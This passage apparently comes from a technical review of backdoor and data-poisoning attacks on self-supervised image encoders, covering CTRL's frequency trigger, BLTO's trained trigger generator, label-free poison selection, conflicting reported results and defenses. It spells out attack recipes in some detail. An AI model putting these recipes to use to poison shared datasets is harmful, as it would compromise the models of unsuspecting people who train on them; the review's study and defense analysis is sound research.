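Noisy Alignment leads on three methods, by very different margins, and BLTO leads on BYOL. BLTO reached 99% on CIFAR-10, where Noisy Alignment reached 73% to 86%. Chen and colleagues discount BLTO's figures because its triggered images resemble the target class so strongly that even clean encoders assign most of the triggered CIFAR-10 images to that class.

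The comparison with CorruptEncoder+ is uneven because Noisy Alignment used about 650 reference images, as many as it used poisons. Saha and colleagues needed the same number of target-class images, while CorruptEncoder used three. The extra images probably account for some of the difference in results. On CIFAR-10, Noisy Alignment's success rate leveled off only at around 1,000 reference images. That experiment used about 2,500 poisons, which is 5% of CIFAR-10's training set, not the 0.5% the paper states.

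In further tests with MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, the success rate was about 98% when every poison had the same arrangement, such as the reference image always on the left, compared with 84.8% for a random mixture. Chen and colleagues kept the mixture because they expected it to generalize better. Shrinking the trigger from 50 to 30 pixels cut the success rate to 53%, and at 10 pixels the attack failed. The success rate also fell when the reference images and the downstream task came from a different dataset than the pretraining images, to 59% for STL-10 and 43% for CIFAR-10.

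### Conflicting results for the same attacks

Chen and colleagues measured 55% for CorruptEncoder+ with MoCo v2, while Zhang and colleagues had reported 96% for plain CorruptEncoder, also on a 100-class ImageNet subset that contained the target class. Longer training may be one reason for the gap, since Chen and colleagues trained for 300 passes instead of 200. In their runs with MoCo v2 and BYOL, CorruptEncoder reached 60% to 80% within the first 100 passes and often declined afterward. They suspect that later training weakens the association between the trigger and the reference images because it spreads representations apart.

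Dai and colleagues tested all three attacks on CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoning and "truck" as the target. Noisy Alignment's success rate exceeded 88% with all four pretraining methods, while PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder stayed at about 10%, no better than chance. On ImageNet-100, Noisy Alignment came close to 100% with three of the methods and reached about 85% with MoCo v2. These independent results are stronger than some of those in the original Noisy Alignment paper.

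Dai and colleagues say both attacks failed because they need the target class to be absent from the pretraining data, since clean truck images interfere with the link between trigger and class. The original results contradict this. CorruptEncoder's best figure in its main comparison, 96.2%, was for a class in the pretraining data, and the backdoor version of PoisonedEncoder reached 96.5% for airplanes, one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The decline that Chen and colleagues saw is another possible explanation, since Dai and colleagues trained for 600 passes. It is also unclear which PoisonedEncoder they ran. They describe the version without a trigger, which would not train an encoder to respond to a trigger.

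### Defenses that change the cropping

All three attacks depend on crops that separate the two halves of a poison, so the obvious defense is to crop differently. The table shows accuracy on clean images and the attack success rate, each without and with the defense. The PoisonedEncoder rows are for the version without a trigger.

| Attack | Defense | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
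| PoisonedEncoder | No random cropping | 71.5% → 39.1% | 80% → 10% |
| PoisonedEncoder | Vote among 100 encoders | 71.5% → 43.1% | 80% → 0% |
| CorruptEncoder | No random cropping | 61.2% → 31.1% | 89.9% → 2.0% |
| CorruptEncoder | Localized cropping | 61.2% → 56.3% | 89.9% → 0.9% |
| CorruptEncoder | Distillation, 20% clean data | 61.2% → 58.7% | 89.9% → 1.0% |
| Noisy Alignment | No random cropping | 66.1% → 36.1% | 82.3% → 0.9% |
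| Noisy Alignment | Large crops only | 66.1% → 42.9% | 82.3% → 0.5% |

Training without random cropping stops the attacks but ruins the encoder. Zhang and colleagues propose localized cropping, which reduces accuracy much less. It takes the first crop at random, enlarges that region by 20%, and takes the second crop from within the enlarged region. The two crops then tend to show the same part of the image, so rarely does one contain the object and the other the trigger. The results depend heavily on the amount of enlargement. At 50%, accuracy recovers to 61.0% but the attack succeeds 84% of the time. Chen and colleagues do not report testing localized cropping on Noisy Alignment, though it should work there for the same reason.

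Distillation also reduced Noisy Alignment's success rate to below 1%, but again lowered accuracy. For PoisonedEncoder, further training on clean images lowered the success rate without harming the encoder, but the defender needs a large set of images known to be clean.

Searching the data for poisons works less well. Liu and colleagues removed duplicates and grouped the images by their pixels. This caught PoisonedEncoder's poisons unless the attacker cropped the pictures slightly before joining them. PatchSearch found 84% of the poisons in the attack by Saha and colleagues but only 37% of CorruptEncoder's, whose varied backgrounds make the patches harder to recognize. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the patch with a large, faint pattern, PatchSearch found 17 of 650 poisons, and the attack still had a 72% success rate.

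When used to defend MoCo v2 against Noisy Alignment, PatchSearch removed 38,710 images, nearly a third of the training set. About 300 of them were poisoned. The attack still succeeded 61% of the time after the model was retrained on the remaining images.

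## Triggers made to survive augmentation: CTRL

CorruptEncoder and Noisy Alignment rely on random cropping, but cropping hinders Saha and colleagues' attack, which seems to need the patch in both copies of an image. CTRL replaces the patch with a faint pattern that covers the whole image. Changjiang Li and colleagues posted the attack in 2022 and published it in 2023 in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*.

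### How cropping removes a patch

CIFAR-10 images are 32×32 pixels, and Li and colleagues tested a 5×5 patch. Suppose that both crops are 22×22 pixels, a little under half the image's area. Each crop then has 11 × 11 = 121 possible positions. All of them include a patch in the center of the image, but only one includes a patch in a given corner. If the attacker places the patch at random, both crops contain the whole patch about 26% of the time.

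When Li and colleagues always put the patch in the lower right corner, the attack succeeded on about 11% of CIFAR-10 images, where chance is 10%. Placing the patch at random raised the success rate to between 33% and 53%.

### A wave in the colors

CTRL adds its trigger as follows.

1. Convert the image to a format with one channel for brightness and two for color. The attacker changes only the color channels, because people notice small changes in color less than changes in brightness.
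2. Divide each color channel into blocks of 32×32 pixels and apply the discrete cosine transform, which expresses a block as a sum of waves of different frequencies.
3. Strengthen the waves at two frequencies, 15 and 31, by a fixed amount.
4. Reverse the transform and convert the image back.

Strengthening one wave by $m$ adds the following to the pixel at position $(x, y)$ of an $N \times N$ block, where $u$ and $v$ are the wave's horizontal and vertical frequencies:

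$$\frac{2m}{N}\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{2N}\,\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{2N}$$

The poisoned images use $m = 50$. With the usual scaling of the transform and frequencies above zero, each wave changes a color value by at most about 3 of 255 levels. At test time the attacker can use a stronger trigger, and the default is $m = 100$.

The trigger's waves run across the whole image, so every crop contains part of them. But converting a copy to grayscale removes them, because it discards the color channels. The victims in these tests converted a fifth of the copies, so both copies of an image keep the trigger 64% of the time.

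Frequency triggers predate CTRL. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) used them on supervised classifiers, and *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022) applied one to self-supervised learning a few months before CTRL.

### What the attacker needs, and why strength matters

CTRL's attacker knows nothing about the victim's network, training method or downstream classifier, but must be able to poison images of the target class. The main experiments poison 1% of the training set, which is 500 images each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 1,300 for ImageNet-100. That is a tenth of the target class in CIFAR-10 and the entire class in the other two datasets.

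Li and colleagues explain the attack with a simplified model in which the representation of a triggered image mixes those of the clean image $x$ and the trigger $r$:

$$f(x \oplus r) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,f(r)$$

Here $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's share. Training makes two copies of the triggered image similar. Their similarity expands into terms that compare the clean image with itself, the trigger with itself, and the clean image with the trigger. Raising the last of these, the cross term, pulls the trigger's representation toward the target class. This puts in mathematical form the co-occurrence explanation that Saha and colleagues gave for patches.

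From the model they derive a lower bound on the expected similarity between a triggered image of another class and a clean image of the target class:

$$\alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is how far the encoder falls short of matching two copies perfectly. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 0.40 at $\alpha = 0.5$, rises to 0.55 at $\alpha = 0.78$ and drops below zero at $\alpha = 0.95$. A weak trigger has little effect on the representation, while a very strong one drowns out the object that ties it to the class.

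The formula doesn't prove that strong triggers fail, because a lower bound on the similarity can fall without the similarity itself falling. The experiment is better evidence. As the trigger grew stronger in both the poisoned images and the test images, the success rate on CIFAR-10 rose to 100% and then fell to zero.

### CTRL against the patch

Li and colleagues compared CTRL with the randomly placed patch on encoders pretrained with SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam. They shrank the ImageNet-100 images to 64×64 pixels and trained each downstream classifier on 50 labeled images per class. The table gives attack success rates at 1% poisoning.

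| Dataset | Trigger | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 33.2% | 46.2% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CTRL | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Patch | 4.2% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CTRL | 68.8% | 42.3% | 83.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | Patch | 10.2% | 7.6% | 5.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | CTRL | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% |

CTRL does best in every comparison, and clean accuracy stayed close to that of clean encoders. But none of these success rates is close to the figure of at least 99% in the paper's abstract, which is for SimCLR on CIFAR-10 with a test-time trigger of strength 250, five times the strength used in the poisons. At strength 50, the success rate in the same test was 36%.

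The success rate also depends heavily on the number of poisons. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, it was close to 50% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and about 24% at 0.1%. The choice of network mattered too, with the success rate falling from 85% with a ResNet-18 to 55% with SqueezeNet and 38% with ShuffleNet-V2, two smaller networks. These results hardly support Li and colleagues' description of the attack as insensitive to the choice of network.

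CTRL can still do harm when the downstream task lacks the target class. With an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-100 and a classifier for CIFAR-10, the trigger lowered accuracy from 55.7% to 20.5%. Triggered images tended to end up in classes related to the target, such as "bus", "pickup truck" and "train" when the target was "truck".

### What blur does to the trigger

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the victims cropped, flipped and recolored their images but did not blur them, although blur is a common augmentation. A wave at frequency 31 is the finest pattern that fits in a 32-pixel block, and blur removes fine patterns. Chen and colleagues measured this effect in the Noisy Alignment paper, as did Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, which introduced the BLTO attack.

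| Source | Dataset and method | CTRL without blur | CTRL with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 81.1% | 22.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-10, BYOL | 67.9% | 13.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-10, SimSiam | 68.5% | 13.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-10, MoCo v2 | 40.1% | 11.2% |
| Sun and colleagues | ImageNet-100, SimSiam | 35.6% | 1.0% |

With blur, the original ranking reverses. Chen and colleagues' patch succeeded on 40% to 69% of CIFAR-10 images, far more than CTRL, though it was somewhat larger than the patch Li and colleagues used. On ImageNet-100, CTRL's success rate stayed below 5% with all four methods.

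Dai and colleagues tested CTRL on CIFAR-10 and got attack success rates of 98% with SimCLR, 93% with SimSiam and about 66% with BYOL, but chance level with MoCo v2. Blur may explain the MoCo v2 result, since MoCo v2 added it to the original MoCo recipe. On ImageNet-100, CTRL stayed near chance with every method they tried.

Blur doesn't explain all the variation. Sun and colleagues trained without it on CIFAR-10, and the attack still succeeded only 24% to 35% of the time. Their encoders reached about 90% clean accuracy, compared with about 80% in the CTRL paper, and they attribute the gap to how the victim trains. If they are right, CTRL's published results may overstate the risk to a victim who trains well.

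### How the two kinds of training learn a backdoor

In supervised training, a model can learn the backdoor separately from its ordinary task. It learns to associate the trigger with airplanes directly from the "airplane" label on poisoned images, and it can learn what airplanes look like from clean images. In contrastive training, the encoder has to learn both from the same poisoned images. The visible airplane keeps these images close to other airplanes, and the shared trigger connects them to one another.

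Li, Pang and colleagues, most of whom had worked on CTRL, tested this account in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023). They poisoned 1% of the same three datasets, mostly with CTRL's trigger, and trained both supervised models and encoders.

In supervised training, the loss on the poisoned images fell to almost zero within a few passes over the data, well before the loss on clean images. In contrastive training, the two fell at a similar pace. The two kinds of training use different losses, which weakens the comparison. But when Li and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored encoder on labeled data with 50 new poisoned images, the loss on the poisoned images again fell much faster, so the labels seem to cause the difference.

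Supervised and self-supervised encoders also place poisoned images differently relative to clean images of the target class. Li and colleagues looked at which images lay nearest to clean target-class images in the encoder's output. In supervised models, poisoned images were about as rare among these neighbors as images of unrelated classes, even though the model gave the poisoned images the target label. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, poisoned images made up about 31% of the neighbors, as many as clean images of the target class did.

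Supervised models and self-supervised encoders differed most clearly when the trigger was strengthened. Li and colleagues estimated how much of a clean image's representation survives when the trigger is added. In supervised models, the attack kept working close to 100% of the time even when almost none survived. In encoders, the attack worked best while part of the original information remained, then collapsed as the trigger grew stronger. Success also rose and then fell as patch triggers got larger. With BYOL on CIFAR-10, it was 35% for a patch 5 pixels wide, 66% for 10 pixels and 2% for 15.

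### Which supervised defenses fail

Many defenses for supervised models look for poisoned images that the model learns unusually fast or represents separately from clean images. Neither sign is reliable in contrastive training. The table compares four defenses against CTRL's trigger on CIFAR-10, with SimCLR as the contrastive method.

| Defense | What it does | Supervised model | Contrastive encoder |
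|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Isolates the 1% of images that the model learns fastest | Finds 92.8% of poisons | Finds 2.4% |
| SCAn | Looks for two distinct groups within one class | Detects 63% of triggered images | Detects 28% |
| Fine-pruning | Removes neurons that clean images rarely activate | Removes the backdoor after about 240 neurons | Lowers accuracy about as fast as the attack's success |
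| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs a trigger for each class and flags scores above 2 | Scores 1.47 | Scores 0.72 |

The SCAn figures are for a false-alarm rate of 0.5% on clean images. Activation clustering, which checks whether a class splits into two clusters, also failed to identify the target class in the contrastive setting, even when Li and colleagues supplied the labels it requires.

Some of these detection failures also occur in supervised learning. Neural Cleanse missed the frequency trigger in both the supervised model and the encoder. It detected a patch trigger in the supervised model, with a score of 4.57, but missed the same kind of patch in the encoder. STRIP, which blends other pictures into an input to see whether the prediction changes, caught only 1.1% of CTRL's triggered images at a 1% false alarm rate. It also caught only 2.4% for a supervised clean-label patch attack, compared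 with 30.6% for a dirty-label one, so its weakness seems to have more to do with clean labels than with contrastive learning.

Li and colleagues found two approaches that work better. The first looks for the unusually dense cluster that triggered images form, even though it overlaps the target class. With the clustering algorithm DBSCAN, they removed 96.6% of the poisons and 10.2% of the clean images, and retraining on the rest cut the attack's success rate to 13.3%. A stricter setting discarded only 0.4% of the clean images but missed a fifth of the poisons, and the attack still succeeded 43.8% of the time after retraining. A slower algorithm, OPTICS, found 99.6% of the poisons without flagging any clean images, but took an hour and a half instead of ten seconds.

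The second approach, channel Lipschitzness-based pruning, removes the parts of the network that can react most strongly to small changes in their input. It needs no data. At a well-chosen setting, it lowered the attack's success rate to 14.3% and left accuracy at 80.4%, but it worked over a much narrower range of settings than it did for the supervised model.

Dai and colleagues found similar dense clusters and propose using them to trace the use of a dataset. Its owner could plant triggers in it and later test whether someone else's encoder groups triggered images too tightly, which would suggest that the encoder was trained on the dataset.

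### BLTO: training the trigger against a simulated victim

CTRL uses frequencies chosen by hand. BLTO instead trains a network to produce the trigger, using a simulated victim to find triggers that survive training. INACTIVE, the invisible trigger from 2025, also comes from a trained network, but its attacker edits the encoder, while BLTO's attacker can only poison data.

Sun and colleagues argue that fixed triggers have a problem besides augmentation. Contrastive training pushes different images apart, which works against a pattern that makes all the poisoned images alike. Their generator therefore adapts the pattern to each image, changing no pixel by more than 8 of 255 levels.

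The attacker solves two nested problems:

$$\max_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[s\big(f_\theta(t_1(g_\psi(x))),\; f_\theta(t_2(r))\big)\Big] \quad \text{with} \quad \theta = \arg\min_{\theta'} L\big(\theta';\, D \cup g_\psi(R)\big)$$

Here $g_\psi$ is the generator, $x$ is an ordinary image, $r$ is an image from the set $R$ of target-class images, $t_1$ and $t_2$ are random augmentations, $s$ is similarity, and $L$ is the contrastive loss on the clean data $D$ plus the poisons. The attacker trains the simulated encoder $f_\theta$ for a few steps on the poisoned data, then adjusts the generator so that the encoder represents any triggered image similarly to target-class images. The attacker repeats these two steps many times and regularly restarts the encoder from scratch so that the generator doesn't overfit to one encoder.

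On CIFAR-10 with SimSiam, the full attack succeeded on 85% of images, but on only 17% without training the simulated encoder and 12% without adjusting the generator.

Sun and colleagues say their attacker needs no information about the victim's pretraining method, network, settings or data. Their tests largely support this for the method and the network. A generator trained against SimSiam also worked on SimCLR and BYOL, and one trained against a ResNet-34 succeeded on 83% of images when the victim used a vision transformer.

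The attacker needs a plausible guess at which augmentations the victim will use. The attacker's simulation used cropping, flipping, recoloring, graying and blur, and the victims used either all of these or all except blur. The results therefore don't show what happens when a victim uses an augmentation that the attacker left out.

The attack also needs a lot of data. The attacker had 500 target-class images for each CIFAR dataset and 1,300 for ImageNet-100, and ran the simulation on the rest of the victim's training set. In one test, the attacker worked with CIFAR-10 while the victim trained mostly on CIFAR-100, and the attack still succeeded at least 95% of the time.

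In the main comparison, at 1% poisoning and without blur, BLTO was far ahead of both older attacks.

| Dataset | Patch | CTRL | BLTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13–21% | 24–35% | 85–95% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10–42% | 53–86% | 86–92% |
| ImageNet-100 | 6–14% | 36–47% | 96–99.8% |

The ranges cover SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam. Adding blur made no real difference to BLTO on ImageNet-100, where the attack succeeded on 99.1% of images. Dai and colleagues confirmed success rates above 90% on CIFAR-10, with a drop of about ten points on ImageNet-100.

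It is less clear how much of this success comes from a backdoor. BLTO's triggered images also fool clean encoders, and when Chen and colleagues subtracted the success rates on those encoders, only 9 to 18 percentage points remained on CIFAR-10 and 23 to 47 on ImageNet-100. Sun and colleagues report a success rate of about 10% on clean encoders for CIFAR-10, which is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' results unless the two groups tested clean encoders with different triggers.

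One of Sun and colleagues' results fits Chen and colleagues' reading. After they distilled a backdoored encoder into a new one using the full clean CIFAR-10 training set, the attack still succeeded 81% of the time. Chen and colleagues measured about the same rate on encoders trained without poisoned data, so the distillation may have removed the backdoor and left a trigger that works without a backdoor. Sun and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that the backdoor resists the defense.

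## Choosing what to poison without labels: the no-label backdoor (2024)

CTRL and BLTO improve the trigger, but their attacker still needs at least 500 images of the target class. Wang and colleagues dropped that requirement in 2024. Their attacker uses an ordinary patch as the trigger and concentrates on choosing which images to poison.

### An attacker who republishes a dataset

Large image collections can be hard to get. Google keeps JFT-300M, its collection of 300 million images, private. ImageNet requires permission, and official downloads can be slow. People therefore share unauthorized copies through mirrors and personal links, and the attacker in this scenario offers one such copy.

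The attacker can look at every image in the dataset, adds a trigger to a limited number of them and publishes the modified dataset. They did not build the dataset and have no labels for it. They may also not know enough to label the images themselves, as with the electron microscope images in CEM500K. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) also assumes an attacker without labels, but it attacks models whose task is clustering.

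This attacker knows less about the classes than the one Saha and colleagues describe, but much more about the training data. The attacker also needs the victim to download the poisoned copy of the dataset. If the dataset's maker publishes checksums, a victim who compares them will notice the change.

Without labels, the attacker cannot aim at a class. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the attack as untargeted: the downstream classifier should work on clean images and fail on triggered ones. They also report an attack success rate, but they name the target only afterwards, as the class that attracts the most triggered images:

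$$\mathrm{ASR} = \max_{c}\ \Pr\left[F(T(x)) = c \mid y \neq c\right]$$

The notation follows the usual definition, except that $c$ runs over all classes. This class was always the most common one among the poisoned images, unless the poisons were chosen at random. An attacker who can recognize what those images show therefore has a good idea of the target before anyone trains on them. With CEM500K, the attacker might have to try the trigger on a finished classifier to find out.

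### Measuring a choice of images

Saha and colleagues had already shown that a patch on randomly chosen images does little harm. The attacker needs images that share a class, and Wang and colleagues measure how well a selection meets that need with the class consistency rate, the share of the poisoned images that belong to their most common class:

$$\mathrm{CCR} = \max_{c}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[y(x_i) = c\right]$$

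Here $M$ is the number of poisoned images, $y(x_i)$ is the true class of image $x_i$, and the bracketed term is 1 if that class is $c$ and 0 otherwise. Random selection gave a rate of 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 1.7% on ImageNet-100. Calculating the rate requires labels, so the attacker cannot use it to check their selection.

Both selection methods rely on an encoder trained on the clean dataset. Such an encoder tends to give images of the same class similar representations, even though it is trained without labels. In the code that Wang and colleagues published, the attacker pretrains an encoder on the clean images and uses it to select which ones to poison, and the victim then pretrains on the poisoned copy. For a popular dataset, the attacker may be able to download an encoder instead. Once the attacker has an encoder, selection takes about ten seconds on one GPU with either method.

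### Selection by K-means

The simpler method treats groups of similar images as substitutes for classes.

1. Compute the representation of every image with the clean encoder.
2. Sort the images into $K$ groups with k-means, as DeepCluster does.
3. Take the smallest group that contains at least $M$ images.
4. Pick $M$ images from it at random and add the trigger to them.

The third step reflects what Wang and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10. The dataset's classes are equal in size, but the groups ranged from about 2,000 to more than 10,000 images, and the larger groups generally mixed more classes.

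The method's weakness is that k-means starts from random centers and can produce a different grouping each time. In most runs, the selected images were far more consistent than a random choice, but in some, consistency was only about 20%. The main CIFAR-10 results come from a run with 87% consistency. This is close to the 82% average for ten groups, but the standard deviation was 19 percentage points. When Wang and colleagues tried a selection with 45% consistency, the attack was much weaker. An attacker without labels would not know how consistent their selection was.

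The method often worked best when the number of groups, $K$, equaled the true number of classes, which the owner of an unlabeled dataset may not know. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate it with the silhouette score, which compares how close each image is to its own group and to the nearest other group. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, the score peaked at 11 groups. Average consistency was 83% with 11 groups and 70% with 15 or 20.

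The estimate worked on CIFAR-10, but this is an easy case because the dataset's ten classes are balanced and clearly different. Even there, the score hardly distinguished between values of $K$. Every value from 5 to 14 scored between 0.066 and 0.084, on a scale from −1 to 1.

### Contrastive selection

The second method needs no groups and no value for $K$. It considers every image in turn as a possible center, or anchor, and looks for one with many similar images around it and a clear gap beyond them. The score of an anchor $x$ is

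$$\ell(x) = \sum_{x^+ \in P_x} f(x)^\top f(x^+) \;-\; \sum_{x' \in N_x} f(x)^\top f(x')$$

where $f$ is the encoder and the product of two representations measures their similarity. $P_x$ contains the $M$ images most similar to $x$, including $x$ itself, and $N_x$ contains the next $M$. The attacker finds the anchor with the highest score and poisons the images in its $P_x$. With a fixed encoder and dataset, this always gives the same answer.

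For example, suppose a dataset has three images each of ships, cats and dogs, and the attacker may poison three images. Any two ships have a similarity of 0.90. The encoder barely separates cats from dogs, so any two of the six animals have a similarity of about 0.95. A ship and an animal have a similarity of 0.10.

- With a ship as the anchor, the three most similar images are the ships, and their similarities add up to 1 + 0.90 + 0.90 = 2.80. The next three are animals, which add up to 0.30. The score is 2.50.
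- With a cat as the anchor, the three most similar images are the cat itself and two other animals, for a total of 2.90. The next three are also animals, for a total of 2.85. The score is 0.05.

The attacker poisons the three ships. If they had looked only for the tightest group, they would have chosen three animals, most likely a mix of cats and dogs.

K-means with three groups can give different results on these nine images depending on which images it starts from. If it starts from one ship and two animals, it puts the ships in one group and splits the animals, perhaps into two and four. The ships are then the smallest group with at least three images. If it starts from two ships and one animal, it splits the ships into groups of one and two and leaves all six animals together. It stops there because every image is already closest to the center of its own group. The mixed group of six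 animals is then the only one large enough to poison.

Wang and colleagues tested what each half of the score contributes, with SimCLR as the victim's method.

| Selection | Consistency, CIFAR-10 | Success rate, CIFAR-10 | Consistency, ImageNet-100 | Success rate, ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full score | 90.4% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 74.5% |
| Similarity within the group only | 98.3% | 82.5% | 38.8% | 1.8% |
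| Distance from other images only | 62.7% | 39.3% | 44.4% | 3.3% |
| Random | 10.7% | 14.9% | 1.7% | 1.2% |

On ImageNet-100, the attack needed both halves. On CIFAR-10, the most consistent selection was not the most successful, so something besides consistency affects success. The choice of class is a likely candidate.

### The mutual-information argument

Wang and colleagues derive the score from a principle about mutual information. They treat the trigger as a new feature of the dataset, described by a variable $S$ that equals 1 for poisoned images and 0 for the others. An encoder should learn this feature more easily if it is closely tied to what the encoder learns anyway. The attacker should therefore choose the poisons that maximize

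$$I(X; Z^*; S) = I(X; Z^*) - I(X; Z^* \mid S)$$

where $X$ is the image and $Z^*$ the representation that ideal training would produce. Wang and colleagues then assume that a well-trained encoder keeps all the information in an image, which reduces the quantity to

$$I(X; S) = H(X) - H(X \mid S)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. This is how much the image reveals about whether it is poisoned. Since they cannot compute it directly, they replace it with an expression modeled on the InfoNCE loss and simplify that until it becomes the score above.

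The simplified quantity cannot actually rank one selection above another. The attacker decides for each image whether to poison it, so the image determines $S$ completely. In that case $I(X;S)$ equals the entropy of $S$, which depends only on the poisoning rate $p$:

$$I(X; S) = H(S) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.06$, this is 0.33 bits for any choice of images, so a random selection scores the same as one that contains only ships.

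The derivation is flawed because it assumes that the encoder keeps everything about an image. An encoder helps the attacker by discarding much of what distinguishes one ship from another, which places images of ships close together. The contrastive score can rank selections because it uses those similarities. The tests that remove half of the score are therefore better evidence for the method than the derivation is.

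### Results on four pretraining methods

In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues pretrained ResNet-18 encoders on 90% of each training set and trained a linear classifier on the other 10%, with labels. They poisoned 6% of CIFAR-10 and 0.6% of ImageNet-100, which in both cases equals about 60% of the images in one class. The trigger was a 3×3 patch on CIFAR-10 and a randomly placed patch one sixth as wide as the image on ImageNet-100.

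The methods included Barlow Twins, which also trains on two copies of each image but uses no negatives. It avoids collapse by making the entries of the representation uncorrelated. The table gives the attack success rate, with accuracy on triggered images in parentheses.

| Dataset | Method | Random | K-means | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 15% (69%) | 99% (11%) | 88% (20%) |
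| CIFAR-10 | MoCo v2 | 9% (80%) | 44% (41%) | 62% (41%) |
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 6% (86%) | 48% (48%) | 41% (55%) |
| CIFAR-10 | Barlow Twins | 12% (75%) | 20% (40%) | 44% (43%) |
| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 1% (59%) | 40% (35%) | 74% (19%) |
| ImageNet-100 | MoCo v2 | 1% (68%) | 12% (59%) | 50% (39%) |
| ImageNet-100 | BYOL | 7% (53%) | 24% (52%) | 72% (23%) |
| ImageNet-100 | Barlow Twins | 1% (68%) | 20% (57%) | 74% (23%) |

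Accuracy on clean images stayed within one percentage point of the accuracy with randomly selected poisons. In nearly every case, both methods lowered accuracy on triggered images far more than random selection did. The exception is BYOL on ImageNet-100, where K-means selection lowered it less than two points further than random selection.

Contrastive selection was clearly better on ImageNet-100, but neither selection method was better overall on CIFAR-10. There, K-means had the higher success rate on SimCLR and BYOL and lowered accuracy slightly more on Barlow Twins. Since the stated aim is to make the classifier fail, accuracy may be the fairer measure, and K-means did better by that measure on three of the four self-supervised methods. The two measures differed sharply in the Barlow Twins run, where only 20% of triggered images went to the most common wrong class but accuracy fell to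 40%.

Two newer pretraining methods, MoCo v3 and DINO (which trains a network to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself), gave similar results on ImageNet-100. Attacks using contrastive selection succeeded on 70% of triggered images with MoCo v3 and 55% with DINO, compared with 37% and 21% for K-means selection. The DINO encoders reached only about 44% accuracy on clean images, so their results are weak evidence about a well-trained DINO model.

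The selection methods also work with another trigger. When Wang and colleagues faintly blended a Hello Kitty picture into the poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the attack succeeded on 71% of images with K-means selection, 74% with contrastive selection, and 27% with random selection.

With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, both methods kept a success rate above 50% at poisoning rates from 2% to 10%. K-means did better between 3% and 6%, while contrastive selection approached 100% at the highest rates. K-means probably does worse at those rates because it needs a group with at least as many images as the attacker wants to poison, and the larger groups are more mixed.

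### How much do labels help?

Wang and colleagues repeated the SimCLR attacks to find out what the attacker loses by having no labels. This time, they took all the poisoned samples for each method from the class it had mostly selected from before.

| Dataset | Selection method | Success rate without labels | Success rate with labels, same class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | K-means | 98.8% | 99.6% |
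| CIFAR-10 | Contrastive | 88.2% | 95.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | K-means | 40.3% | 53.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | Contrastive | 74.5% | 75.0% |

With SimCLR on ImageNet-100, contrastive selection comes within 1% of the attacker with labels, in both success rate and accuracy on triggered images. Only about two of the roughly 700 selected images belonged to another class, so the two attackers were poisoning nearly equivalent sets. The paper states the 1% figure for SimCLR generally, but it does not hold on CIFAR-10, where almost a tenth of the selected images came from other classes and the gap was 7 points in success rate and 5.5 in accuracy.

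On ImageNet-100, contrastive selection beat K-means by 34 points. But even with perfect labels, the class chosen by contrastive selection gave a success rate 21 points higher than the one chosen by K-means, so much of the difference came from which class each method chose rather than how cleanly it picked out that class. Contrastive selection may tend to find classes that are easy to attack, since it looks for a compact group far from other images, but one class per method is too few to tell this from luck.

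The choice of class may also help explain why attackers without labels appear to do better than earlier attackers who had them. With MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, contrastive selection reached 50%, while Saha and colleagues averaged 9% over ten known classes, some of which hardly worked. Wang and colleagues also poisoned slightly more images and trained the downstream classifier on ten times the share of labels.

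No independent test has settled how strong the no-label attack is. Dai and colleagues did not include it among the six attacks they reran. In their ImageNet-100 runs, Saha and colleagues' patch failed, but that does not rule out a no-label attack with the same kind of trigger. Dai and colleagues blame the failure on keeping the patch the same size as on CIFAR-10, where it covers far more of the image, and Wang and colleagues enlarged their patch for ImageNet-100.

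### Dependence on the encoder and the dataset

Contrastive selection avoids the randomness of k-means, but it can still select poor samples to poison if the encoder is unsuitable. Wang and colleagues selected CIFAR-10 poisons with four encoders and used each set to attack SimCLR.

| Attacker's encoder | K-means: consistency | K-means: success rate | Contrastive: consistency | Contrastive: success rate |
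|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 86.9% | 98.8% | 90.4% | 88.2% |
| MoCo v2 | 94.6% | 94.4% | 95.4% | 86.5% |
| BYOL | 97.4% | 92.5% | 88.2% | 97.2% |
| Barlow Twins | 83.0% | 84.8% | 65.4% | 59.2% |

The paper describes the four encoders as comparably effective, which fits the results for all but Barlow Twins. With Barlow Twins, a third of the images chosen by contrastive selection came from outside the main class, and the success rate was almost 30 points lower than with SimCLR. The attacker would have no labels with which to detect this problem, as with an unlucky k-means run.

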